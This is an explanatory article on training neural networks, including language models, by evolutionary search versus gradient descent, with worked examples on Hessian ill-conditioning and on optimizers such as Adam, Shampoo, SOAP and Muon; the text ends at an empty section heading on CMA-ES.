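# Evolutionary and brute-force search over neural-network weights: the case against relying on gradients, and what search costs

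## What does it mean to train a network by search instead of by gradients?

Evolutionary and brute-force search methods train a neural network by making many altered copies of it, scoring each one, and keeping or averaging the alterations that helped. Developers instead train nearly all large networks, including language models, with gradient descent, which uses calculus to work out how each weight, or adjustable number, in the network should change. Search needs only a score for each copy. The idea goes back to engineering experiments in Berlin in the 1960s. It drew wide attention in 2017, when two company laboratories used it to train game-playing networks, and since 2025 researchers have applied it to language models with billions of weights.

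### Gradients and what they cost

A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of a game screen or a passage of text, as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token.

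Training a network means lowering its loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. In games and robotics, researchers usually maximize a reward instead, which is equivalent because a loss is a reward with its sign reversed.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, subtracts the result from the weights, and repeats with a gradient computed at the new weights. It is slow where the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, and much of the case for search starts from this problem.

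One could measure the slopes by nudging a single weight, rerunning the network, noting the change in loss, and repeating this for each weight. For a billion weights, that takes a billion forward passes per step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input, using each layer's results to compute the next.

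Computing the gradient by backpropagation takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass takes about 4. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, explains why. Each layer needs the slope of the loss with respect to its weights, and also with respect to its inputs so that backpropagation can continue to the layer before. Each of these takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the total of 6 to define training compute, and this is still the usual rule of thumb. It leaves out most of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is a small share of the total unless the text is very long.

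A full gradient therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, however many weights the network has. A search method skips the backward pass, so each evaluation takes a third as much arithmetic, but scoring three copies of the network on the same data takes as much as one gradient step. One update takes as much as ten gradient steps with 30 copies, and more than three thousand with 10,000 copies.

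### Guessing, breeding and averaging

The simplest search method is random search, or blind guessing, which repeatedly draws a complete set of weights at random, scores it, and keeps the best set found so far. Earlier results don't affect later draws.

Genetic algorithms, which go back to the computer scientist John Holland, keep a population of weight settings and update it in generations. Selection discards the settings with low scores. Recombination, or crossover, makes a child by taking some weights from one parent and the rest from another, and mutation adds small random changes. Each generation starts from the best settings from the last one, so progress accumulates. The algorithm still uses little of the information in the scores, because it treats a setting that just missed the cutoff the same as one that failed completely.

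For large networks, "evolution strategy" (ES) now usually means a method that keeps a single central set of weights and uses every candidate's score to move it. *The Basics*, a textbook chapter on evolutionary algorithms, explains that weak candidates are worth using because they carry information about what not to do, which selection throws away.

One update goes like this. Draw N noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N, each with one random number per weight from the standard normal distribution. Multiply each vector by the perturbation scale σ and add it to the current weights θ, which gives N perturbed copies. Run every copy and record its score F. Then move the weights:

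θ_new = θ + α × (1/σ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N) / N

The update is the average of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its score, then divided by σ and multiplied by the learning rate α. Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI set out this form in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and later work on language models starts from it. For example, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule with the 1/σ folded into the learning rate.

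### One update by hand

Suppose a network has only two weights and the loss L = w₁² + 3w₂², so the best weights are (0, 0). Training starts at (1, 1), where the loss is 4. The score is minus the loss, σ is 0.1, and the search tries four perturbations.

| Noise vector | Perturbed weights | Loss | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 4.84 | (−4.84, −4.84) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 3.24 | (3.24, 3.24) |
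| (1, −0.5) | (1.1, 0.95) | 3.92 | (−3.92, 1.96) |
| (−1, 0.5) | (0.9, 1.05) | 4.12 | (4.12, −2.06) |

The last column sums to (−1.40, −1.70). Dividing by four, the number of copies, gives (−0.35, −0.425), and dividing by σ gives (−3.5, −4.25). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.65, 0.575), and the loss falls from 4 to about 1.41.

For comparison, the exact gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 6), so the steepest way down is (−2, −6). A gradient step with the same learning rate lands on (0.8, 0.4), where the loss is 1.12. The ES estimate has the right signs but the wrong proportions. Its error shrinks with more noise vectors, and for this loss the average over infinitely many would be exactly (−2, −6).

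The noise vectors in the table come in opposite pairs. The first vector alone would have given an estimate of (−48.4, −48.4). Most of that is the starting loss of 4 divided by σ, which carries no information about direction, and the opposite vector cancels it. This is why Salimans and colleagues evaluated perturbations in opposite pairs. They also replaced raw scores with ranks so that a single outlier could not dominate an update. Qiu and colleagues don't use pairs, but they remove the constant part by rescaling each round's scores to an average of zero.

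### An estimated gradient

In the first pair in the table, the two losses differ by 1.60 and the two copies lie 2σ = 0.2 apart along the direction (1, 1), so the loss rises at a rate of 1.60/0.2 = 8 in that direction. The true gradient gives the same figure, 2 + 6. ES uses each pair to measure the slope along one random direction, then adds the directions together in proportion to their slopes. The result is an estimate of the gradient, obtained without differentiating anything. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) classes ES as a zeroth-order method because ES uses only values of the score, not its derivatives.

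Strictly, the method estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the original loss averaged over the whole distribution of perturbations around θ. This averaging helps when the score jumps, as in a game that is either won or lost, because such a score has no useful slope at a point but its average changes smoothly with θ. As σ shrinks, the smoothed loss approaches the original loss, and where the original is smooth, the gradient of the smoothed loss also approaches the original gradient.

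Given the same four scores, a genetic algorithm with one survivor would keep (0.9, 0.9), discard the other three copies and breed from there. A blind guesser would record 3.24 and draw again. Neither estimates a slope. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Uber's AI laboratory, classes ES as a gradient-based method and its own genetic algorithm as gradient-free. This terminology is better, and the distinction matters because if the gradient is a poor direction to follow, a method that uses thousands of evaluations to approximate it may have the same problem.

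The two kinds of search can also behave differently in practice. Such and colleagues put both in a simulated maze with a narrow corridor on the way. In 8 of 10 runs ES stuck near the corridor, and the genetic algorithm did not. Their explanation is that ES raises the average score of the cloud. If a few copies get through the corridor and most crash into its walls, the average falls and ES stays where it is, whereas selection simply keeps the copies that got through. (Neither reached the goal, since the reward led both into a dead end.)

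### From the wind tunnel to Atari

The name "evolution strategy" is much older than the update above and originally referred to a method based on selection. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces it to students at the Technical University of Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg, who wanted a procedure for adjusting physical objects in experiments. In June 1964 they tried it on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then kept the new setting if it was no worse than the old one and otherwise went back. On the plate, this worked better than either adjusting one variable at a time or using a gradient-style procedure. Rechenberg's 1971 dissertation analysed the method on two simple test functions and found that progress per step falls in inverse proportion to the number of variables, which suggests that the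 method would be slow on large networks.

Researchers still use selection-based evolution strategies (ES). In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) ran a very basic version on Atari games and matched or beat OpenAI's version, which estimates a gradient, so the success of ES on those games does not depend on the gradient estimate.

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies (ES) to train networks to play Atari games. OpenAI described the method as "guess and check" on a function that takes a network's million weights as input and returns the total reward. The team compared its results on 51 games with published results for A3C, a leading gradient-based method. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used about three times as many frames of play but about the same amount of computation, because it ran no backward passes and didn't need the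 second network that A3C trains to predict future reward. On simulated robots, ES needed up to about eight times as much experience as a gradient-based method on the harder walking and hopping tasks, but less on several easier ones.

Speed was the more striking result. The workers had to exchange only scores, because each knew the random seeds the others used and could rebuild their noise vectors. A simulated humanoid took 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine, but only 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

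Sources disagree on how many copies OpenAI used for each update. Such and colleagues put the population at 10,000, and Qiu and colleagues give 10,000 or more for the early work in general. Sarkar and colleagues put the maximum at 1,440. The humanoid run used 1,440 cores, and Salimans and colleagues report numbers of workers, so the smaller figure may be a worker count mistaken for a population size. The larger figure is more likely, because Such and colleagues were working with OpenAI's released code.

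Such and colleagues then tested whether selection alone could train networks of this kind, using a deliberately simple genetic algorithm. Each generation had 1,000 networks of just over 4 million weights. The best 20 became parents, and the single best survived unchanged. Each child was a copy of one parent with Gaussian noise added, without recombination. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, ES and DQN (another gradient-based method) each had the top score on three, and A3C had it on four. The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13, but random search beat ES, DQN and A3C on at least three games each. On the harder humanoid task, the genetic algorithm used a population of 12,500 and a network of about 167,000 weights. It trained the humanoid to walk, but it took roughly 15 times as long as ES and ended slightly worse.

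These results come from games, which favor search over gradient descent. Backpropagation can't run through an Atari console, so A3C and its relatives must also estimate their gradients from sampled play, and the estimates are noisy. Search has a much harder standard to meet when a language model learns to predict the next token, because backpropagation then gives the exact gradient for every batch of text, using the compute of three forward passes. The networks in the game experiments were also small. Qiu and colleagues have since fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using only 30 copies per update, while Sarkar and colleagues used more than a million copies to train a small one from scratch.

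## How does an ill-conditioned Hessian slow gradient descent?

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction in the space of weights. It is ill-conditioned when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, as it usually does. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction, and the sharpest curvature limits how large that rate can be. With a rate small enough for the sharpest direction, each step barely moves the weights along the flat ones.

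### The limit on the learning rate

Take one weight w and the loss ½aw². The constant a is the curvature, and the best weight is 0. The gradient is aw, so a step with learning rate η gives

w_new = w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must stay below 2/a. With a larger η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

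The same rule applies to a quadratic loss with many weights. The eigenvectors of its Hessian are perpendicular directions along which the error evolves independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the learning rate must stay below 2/20 = 0.1. At 0.09, gradient descent converges in both directions. At 0.11, it still converges along the flat direction but diverges along the steep one, so the run fails.

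The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The two-weight loss from the earlier worked update, w₁² + 3w₂², has curvatures of 2 and 6, so κ is 3. Its learning rate must stay below 2/6 for gradient descent to converge. The best learning rate is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures, or 2/8 = 0.25, because the error then shrinks equally fast in both directions. Each step multiplies it by 0.5 in one direction and −0.5 in the other. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) shows that, in general, each step at the best learning rate leaves at most (κ−1)/(κ+1) of the error. For large κ this is close to 1 − 2/κ, so the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to κ.

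Momentum is the cheapest remedy. It adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. Along a flat direction successive steps agree and build up, while along a steep one they alternate in sign and partly cancel. In the standard version, the error along a direction of curvature a shrinks by a factor of about √β per step, whatever a is, as long as ηa lies between (1−√β)² and (1+√β)². Matching the smallest curvature to the lower end and the largest to the upper end gives √κ = (1+√β)/(1−√β), or

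√β = (√κ−1)/(√κ+1)

The number of steps now grows with the square root of κ. Suppose κ is 10,000 and the aim is to cut the error a thousandfold:

| Method | Share of the error left after each step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998 | about 34,500 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 99/101, or 0.980 | about 345 |
| Newton's method | 0 | 1 |

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. On a quadratic loss, the slope is the curvature times the distance to the minimum, so the division gives exactly the distance to move. Real losses are not quadratic, so Newton's method needs more than one step. The Hessian's size is a bigger obstacle, because a network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and the work of inverting a matrix grows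 roughly with the cube of its width.

Practical methods therefore use an approximation to the inverse Hessian that takes less computation to obtain, a technique called preconditioning. *Hunting the Hessian* (Udell, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, presents preconditioning as a change of variables. In the two-weight example, writing w₂ as z₂/√3 turns the loss into w₁² + z₂², which curves equally in both directions, so κ falls from 3 to 1. A gradient step in the new variables is the same as a step in the old ones with the gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix, the preconditioner, so the optimizer can keep the old variables and only has to find a good matrix.

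### What researchers have measured in real networks

The Hessian of a large network is too big to write out, but multiplying it by a chosen vector takes little compute. One moves the weights slightly forwards and then slightly backwards along the vector, computes the gradient at both points, and divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. Repeating this from random starting vectors gives an approximate histogram of the Hessian's eigenvalues, known as the spectrum.

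Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, first did this for image classifiers with more than ten million weights. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but vanished within the first 1% of training steps. This left a mass of eigenvalues near zero and, in some networks, a few isolated large ones. Networks with these outliers trained slowly. Their gradients pointed mostly along the few steep directions, so the weights moved little along the many flat ones. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch of data, almost removed the outliers, and training sped up.

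Ghorbani and colleagues also compared two nearly identical networks that computed those averages differently. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were almost the same, but the networks trained at very different speeds. The largest curvature limits the learning rate but does not determine how long training takes.

The derivation above also assumes fixed curvature, but a network's curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained small networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. In one image classifier, trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. On a quadratic loss, that change would lower the largest safe learning rate from about 0.3 to 0.0009.

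With ordinary learning rates, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there. Cohen and colleagues named this state the edge of stability. In a run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic analysis predicts. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge, and the loss then fell unevenly over the long run. When the team cut the learning rate in another run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher value of 2/η.

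So the limit of 2/η is real, but the curvature also adjusts to the learning rate. Staying below the limit is a poor strategy because it slows training. One network took 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness under the limit throughout, and 1,000 steps at a higher one. These results apply to training on the full dataset at once. With the random batches that developers normally use, sharpness does not level off at a particular value, though the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly.

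### Where the imbalance comes from

Language is one source of ill-conditioning. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word appears a hundredth as often as the most common. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a quadratic loss that has one weight per word. Each word's term counts in proportion to its frequency, so the curvatures are the word frequencies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words under Zipf's law, κ is 100,000, and by the formula above plain gradient descent would need about 345,000 steps to cut the error a thousandfold.

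Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, a small version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. They split the training text into ten equal groups by word frequency. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random batch of data, made little or no progress on the group with the rarest words. Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, made progress on all ten. Each rare word matters little on its own, but together they make up a large share of any text, so failing to learn them keeps the average loss high.

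They then produced the same failure with images of handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to the ten original ones, so that the rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent stalled on that half. It did converge when they ran it for much longer, so the rare classes slowed it down but did not trap it.

The architecture of language models contributes too. A Transformer, the standard design, combines parts that do different jobs, such as the tables that turn tokens into numbers and the attention matrices that relate tokens to one another. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared Transformers with image networks, on which SGD works about as well as Adam. The full Hessian spectra were much alike, although the researchers had expected those of Transformers to look worse. But when they measured each part separately,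 the spectra differed greatly between the parts of a Transformer and were similar across the layers of an image network. A single learning rate works badly for parts that differ this much. When the researchers rescaled the layers of a simple four-layer network to make them less alike, SGD fell further behind Adam as the differences grew.

Depth can worsen conditioning even when the data are perfectly balanced. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, proved this for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. Under their assumptions, the nonzero eigenvalues form two clusters, and the ratio between the clusters grows in proportion to the number of layers. Simulations with two to seven layers matched the prediction. A hundred layers would give a ratio of about 100, which is modest compared with the effect of word frequencies.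 Practical networks also have features that counteract the effect of depth. Zhao and colleagues show mathematically how batch normalization and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, can improve conditioning. They also found that deleting weights from an image network before training raised its condition number and slowed training.

### Why κ is hard to define for a network

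The formulas hold only when every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. If any eigenvalue is zero, computing κ means dividing by zero, and large networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards in that direction, like the top of a hill. Gradient descent then moves away from the top at an accelerating rate, which lowers the loss, but κ is meaningless because that direction has no minimum to converge to.

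It is unclear how common strong negative curvature is in language models. Udell advises ignoring it because most of the negative eigenvalues that researchers have found in trained networks are tiny. But Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They call the result only indicative. They used ten iterations of the method on short passages from one public dataset, and they don't know what text OpenAI trained the model on.

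To get around the problem, Zhao and colleagues use a pseudo-condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest nonzero one. They also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that omits the curvature of the network's own outputs and has no negative eigenvalues. Others report the whole spectrum, or the spectrum of each part of the network. The effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, measures in how many directions the loss curves appreciably. It also bounds the computation that search needs, as shown below.

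A single κ for a large language model would therefore mean little, because it would depend mostly on the cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero. It could also exaggerate the difficulty of training. Being a distance w from the minimum along a direction of curvature a adds only ½aw² to the loss, so stopping short of the minimum along an almost flat direction barely raises the loss. Flat directions matter when their contributions to the loss add up, as those of the rare words do.

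### How Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon precondition

Developers long ago stopped relying on plain gradient descent for language models, and most now use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. A weight whose gradients are consistently a hundred times smaller than another's therefore takes steps of about the same size. In the word-frequency example, each gradient contains the word's frequency as a factor, and dividing by √v cancels it.

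Rescaling each weight separately works only when the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. Suppose the curvature is 100 when two weights rise together, and 1 when one rises as the other falls. Each weight alone has the same curvature, 50.5, so rescaling them separately leaves κ at 100. *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* (Milligan, 2025) describes experiments that rotate the coordinates of the weights before training. In theory, rotation makes no difference to plain gradient descent, but it could improve or ruin Adam's performance, depending on the rotation.

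Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat each layer's weights as a matrix and correct for some of these combined directions. Shampoo keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, where G is the layer's gradient matrix. L captures how gradients in different rows vary together, and R does the same for columns. The update is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4), which shrinks the directions where gradients have been large and enlarges the others. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full preconditioner would have about 280 trillion entries, while L and R have about 17 million each. Computing the inverse powers takes the most work, which grows with the cube of the layer's width.

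SOAP uses the same two averages to find a rotation that makes the gradient's rows and columns roughly uncorrelated. It applies Adam to the rotated gradient, then rotates the result back. In the example where two weights rise together, the rotation would align the steep direction with a single coordinate, which Adam can then rescale.

Muon stores no record of past curvature. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain independent directions and Σ contains their strengths, the singular values. Muon then uses a short series of matrix multiplications to replace M with an approximation of UVᵀ, in which every direction has a strength of about 1. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, points out that Shampoo's update is exactly UVᵀ when its running averages are switched off. In practice,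 Muon handles only some of the weights. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that AdamW still updates the token tables, the output layer and the weights that don't form matrices.

The memory costs differ more than the computing costs. For a square layer, the optimizers store the following for each weight, besides the weight itself:

| Optimizer | What it rescales | Numbers stored per weight |
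|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Each weight separately | 2 |
| Shampoo, with momentum | Correlated rows and columns | 3 or more |
| SOAP | Each coordinate after a rotation | 6 |
| Muon | The singular values of the update | 1 |

Muon adds little arithmetic when batches are large. Khona and colleagues run 16 rounds of its matrix multiplications per step, or about 96n³ operations for an n-by-n layer. Computing the layer's gradient takes 6n² operations per token. With n = 4,096 and their standard batch of 25 million tokens, Muon adds about 0.3% to the layer's arithmetic. Moving data is harder, because developers split a large model's weights across many chips. AdamW can update each fragment separately, but Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, so Khona and colleagues had to write a new system that assigns complete layers to each chip.

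SOAP was also unstable. To save time, the public version recomputes its rotation only about every ten steps, and it leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. With large batches, this made the loss of a 621-million-weight model oscillate before it recovered, and an 8-billion-weight model diverged. Recomputing the rotation at every step with the current gradient fixed the problem but required more computation.

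Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, offer an explanation for why updates like Muon's, which equalize the gradient's singular values, work. The signals entering a layer tend to lie mostly along a few directions, which makes the loss steep for weights that act on those directions and flat for the rest. They measure this concentration with the signals' stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the gradient, they use the nuclear rank, the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, which equals k if there are k equal singular values. Equalizing the gradient's singular values guarantees a larger drop in the loss than a plain gradient step when the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the signals' stable rank. In a small language model, the stable rank stayed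 far below its maximum of 3,072 throughout training.

In their simplified models, this predicted advantage grows in proportion to layer width. The comparison covers only a single step and uses plain gradient descent as the baseline, so it may overstate the gains for large models in practice. Muon's practical competitor is AdamW, which already corrects part of the imbalance.

### How much faster training has become

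Estimates of the gain over AdamW range from 1.1 to about 2 times. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Muon trained models with billions of weights at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency, a result that *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites as the main evidence for Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI used a variant called MuonClip to pretrain Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. This shows that matrix preconditioning is practical at very large scale, but not how much compute it saved.

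*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025), from Stanford, is the main source of doubt about how much matrix preconditioning speeds up training. It compared ten optimizers, each carefully tuned. The fastest all used matrix preconditioning, but they were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the advantage would disappear at the larger sizes used in practice.

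Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the decline comes from poor settings. Tuning a large model by trial and error takes too much compute, so developers take the learning rate and other settings from small models and adjust them with a scaling rule. The right rule differs between optimizers. With rules derived for each optimizer, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. They also argue that such comparisons disagree easily because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. A 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute, so slightly poor settings can hide or create a speed-up of 1.4 times.

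Evidence from larger models favors Qiu, Chen and colleagues. Khona and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on 1 trillion, and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both. They report no single speed-up figure, and the test scores were mixed. On the larger model, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8. The optimizers differed most clearly with large batches, where AdamW got worse as batches grew while Muon and SOAP still trained well with up to 100 million tokens per step. Larger batches mean fewer sequential steps, so a developer with enough chips can finish training sooner.

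Longer training doesn't appear to erode the advantage either. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP. These ratios stayed roughly constant across most of the training lengths tested. In the same experiments, ADANA, an optimizer without matrix preconditioning, began behind Muon and caught up as training lengthened, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better preconditioning may be available by other means. Muon is also still improving. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a version with Adam-style rescaling reached Muon's final loss up to 1.33 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion weights.

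### A wall or a cost?

Ill-conditioning slows gradient descent, but developers have already removed much of the slowdown. Kunstner and colleagues' gradient descent runs eventually converged, and Adam made steady progress on the same rare classes. Matrix methods have since cut the remaining training compute by perhaps a third, if a 1.4- to 1.5-fold gain in efficiency is typical.

The modest gains over AdamW could mean that little of the slowdown from ill-conditioning remains, or that current preconditioners fail to remove most of it. All the optimizers described here work on one weight or one matrix at a time and ignore how a change in one layer alters the best change in another. Zhang and colleagues defend this simplification by pointing to small networks in which most of the Hessian's large entries lie within blocks. Granziol and Juarev tested it on language models by multiplying the Hessian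 by random vectors, with and without the interactions between layers. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, leaving out the interactions produced an error 94% as large as the correct product. For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model, the error was larger than the correct product. Both findings can be true, because billions of small entries can add up to a large effect. If they do, a method that accounted for the interactions with little extra computation might improve on Muon by a wide margin, but no one has yet demonstrated one at scale.

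This weakens the argument for search that rests on conditioning alone. Plain gradient descent takes 34,500 steps in the worked example, but no one uses it to train a large language model, and just adding momentum cuts the count to 345. Search has to outperform preconditioned gradient methods. Some evolution strategies, such as CMA-ES, build their own preconditioner from the scores, but doing so requires evaluations.

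## Does evolutionary search escape the conditioning problem?

The evolution strategies (ES) that researchers now use on language models do not escape the conditioning problem. They add equally strong noise to every weight, so their average update equals or approximates the ordinary gradient, and they slow down along flat directions just as gradient descent does. Some older versions avoid the problem by learning which directions are flat and searching further along them, but the amount they have to learn grows with the square of the number of weights.

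Sarkar and colleagues claim the opposite in the paper that introduced EGGROLL, their method for running ES with very large populations. They write that exploring with a population "mitigates issues like ill-conditioned curvature", and give this as one reason to use ES instead of backpropagation. They also say that the population smooths out irregularities. Smoothing is the obvious mechanism to test, because ES follows the gradient of a smoothed loss.

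### Smoothing a quadratic loss

A quadratic loss with gradient g and Hessian H at the current weights θ satisfies

L(θ + σε) = L(θ) + σ gᵀε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

Now average over all noise vectors ε. The middle term vanishes, because each entry of ε is positive as often as negative. The last term contains products of two entries of ε, which average 0 for two different weights and 1 for a weight paired with itself. Only the diagonal of H remains. Its sum is the trace, tr(H), which also equals the sum of the eigenvalues:

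average of L(θ + σε) = L(θ) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

The Hessian of a quadratic is the same everywhere, so the extra term is a constant. Smoothing therefore raises the loss by the same amount everywhere and leaves the gradient, every curvature and κ unchanged. In the two-weight example, tr(H) is 2 + 6 = 8, so noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.005 × 8 = 0.04. At the starting point the smoothed loss is 4.04 instead of 4, close to the average of about 4.03 for the four copies in the worked update.

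With unlimited copies, then, ES takes exactly the steps of gradient descent. The example with κ = 10,000 still needs about 34,500 updates, and each update now requires evaluating a whole population. Momentum helps as much as before. Adam helps less than one might hope when the population is much smaller than the number of weights, because sampling error then dominates every entry of the ES estimate. That error is about equally large for every weight, so Adam rescales all the entries by nearly the same amount.

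The constant shows up in real training runs. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies per update. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the unperturbed model fell to around zero, yet the model kept improving. By the formula, every copy incurs a penalty of about (σ²/2) tr(H), and the penalties are nearly equal when many directions contribute to the curvature. With 7 billion weights, for example, the lengths of the noise vectors differ by only about 0.001%. The model could still improve because ES compares the copies with one another, so the shared penalty cancels and the differences due to slope remain.

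### Does selection do any better?

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that, when mutations are small, a method that simply keeps what works has the same weakness as gradient-estimating ES. They analysed a single network whose weights all receive Gaussian noise of scale σ at each step. The search always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss. If the loss rises by ΔL, it accepts the mutation with probability e^(−βΔL), where β controls how strict the test is.

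Proposals are symmetric, so without the acceptance test the network would wander at random. The test rejects some uphill moves, and more of them where the slope is steeper, so on average the network drifts downhill. For small σ, the average path over many runs is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and each run adds random noise to that path. If the search accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the network drifts about 0.4σ per step along the downhill gradient, however steep the slope is. This is gradient descent with steps of fixed length, and it needs no population. Whitelam and colleagues also found that the search matched gradient descent in simulations with finite mutations, including one in which a 90-parameter network learned a sine wave.

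The equivalence is exact only as mutation size approaches zero, and it does not cover populations of interacting networks. It therefore does not cover the genetic algorithm that got through the maze corridor where ES got stuck. For ES, Dailey and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, in which ES could match backpropagation's progress per update when it used enough copies, from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

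Selection also slows as κ grows. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (Morinaga and Sakuma, 2021) analyzes a version of Rechenberg's original method that adjusts σ according to how often it keeps a new setting. On any quadratic with a single minimum, this version is guaranteed to converge in a number of evaluations proportional to tr(H) divided by the smallest curvature, which equals κ times the effective rank. In the word-frequency example, κ is 100,000 and the effective rank is about 12, so the ratio is about 1.2 million. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ alone.

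This kind of guarantee only limits how slow the search can be, but Morinaga and Sakuma also cite an older result that gives the actual speed in one case. When half the directions are steep and half are flat, the number of evaluations needed to halve the loss grows in proportion to κ times the number of weights.

Poor conditioning slows the search less when few directions are steep. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) reports simulations with up to 10,000 variables and condition numbers up to a million. In these simulations, progress was always fastest at κ = 1, but it could stay close to that speed when only a few directions were steep. One steep direction adds little to the trace if thousands of others already contribute to it.

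### How CMA-ES learns the curvature

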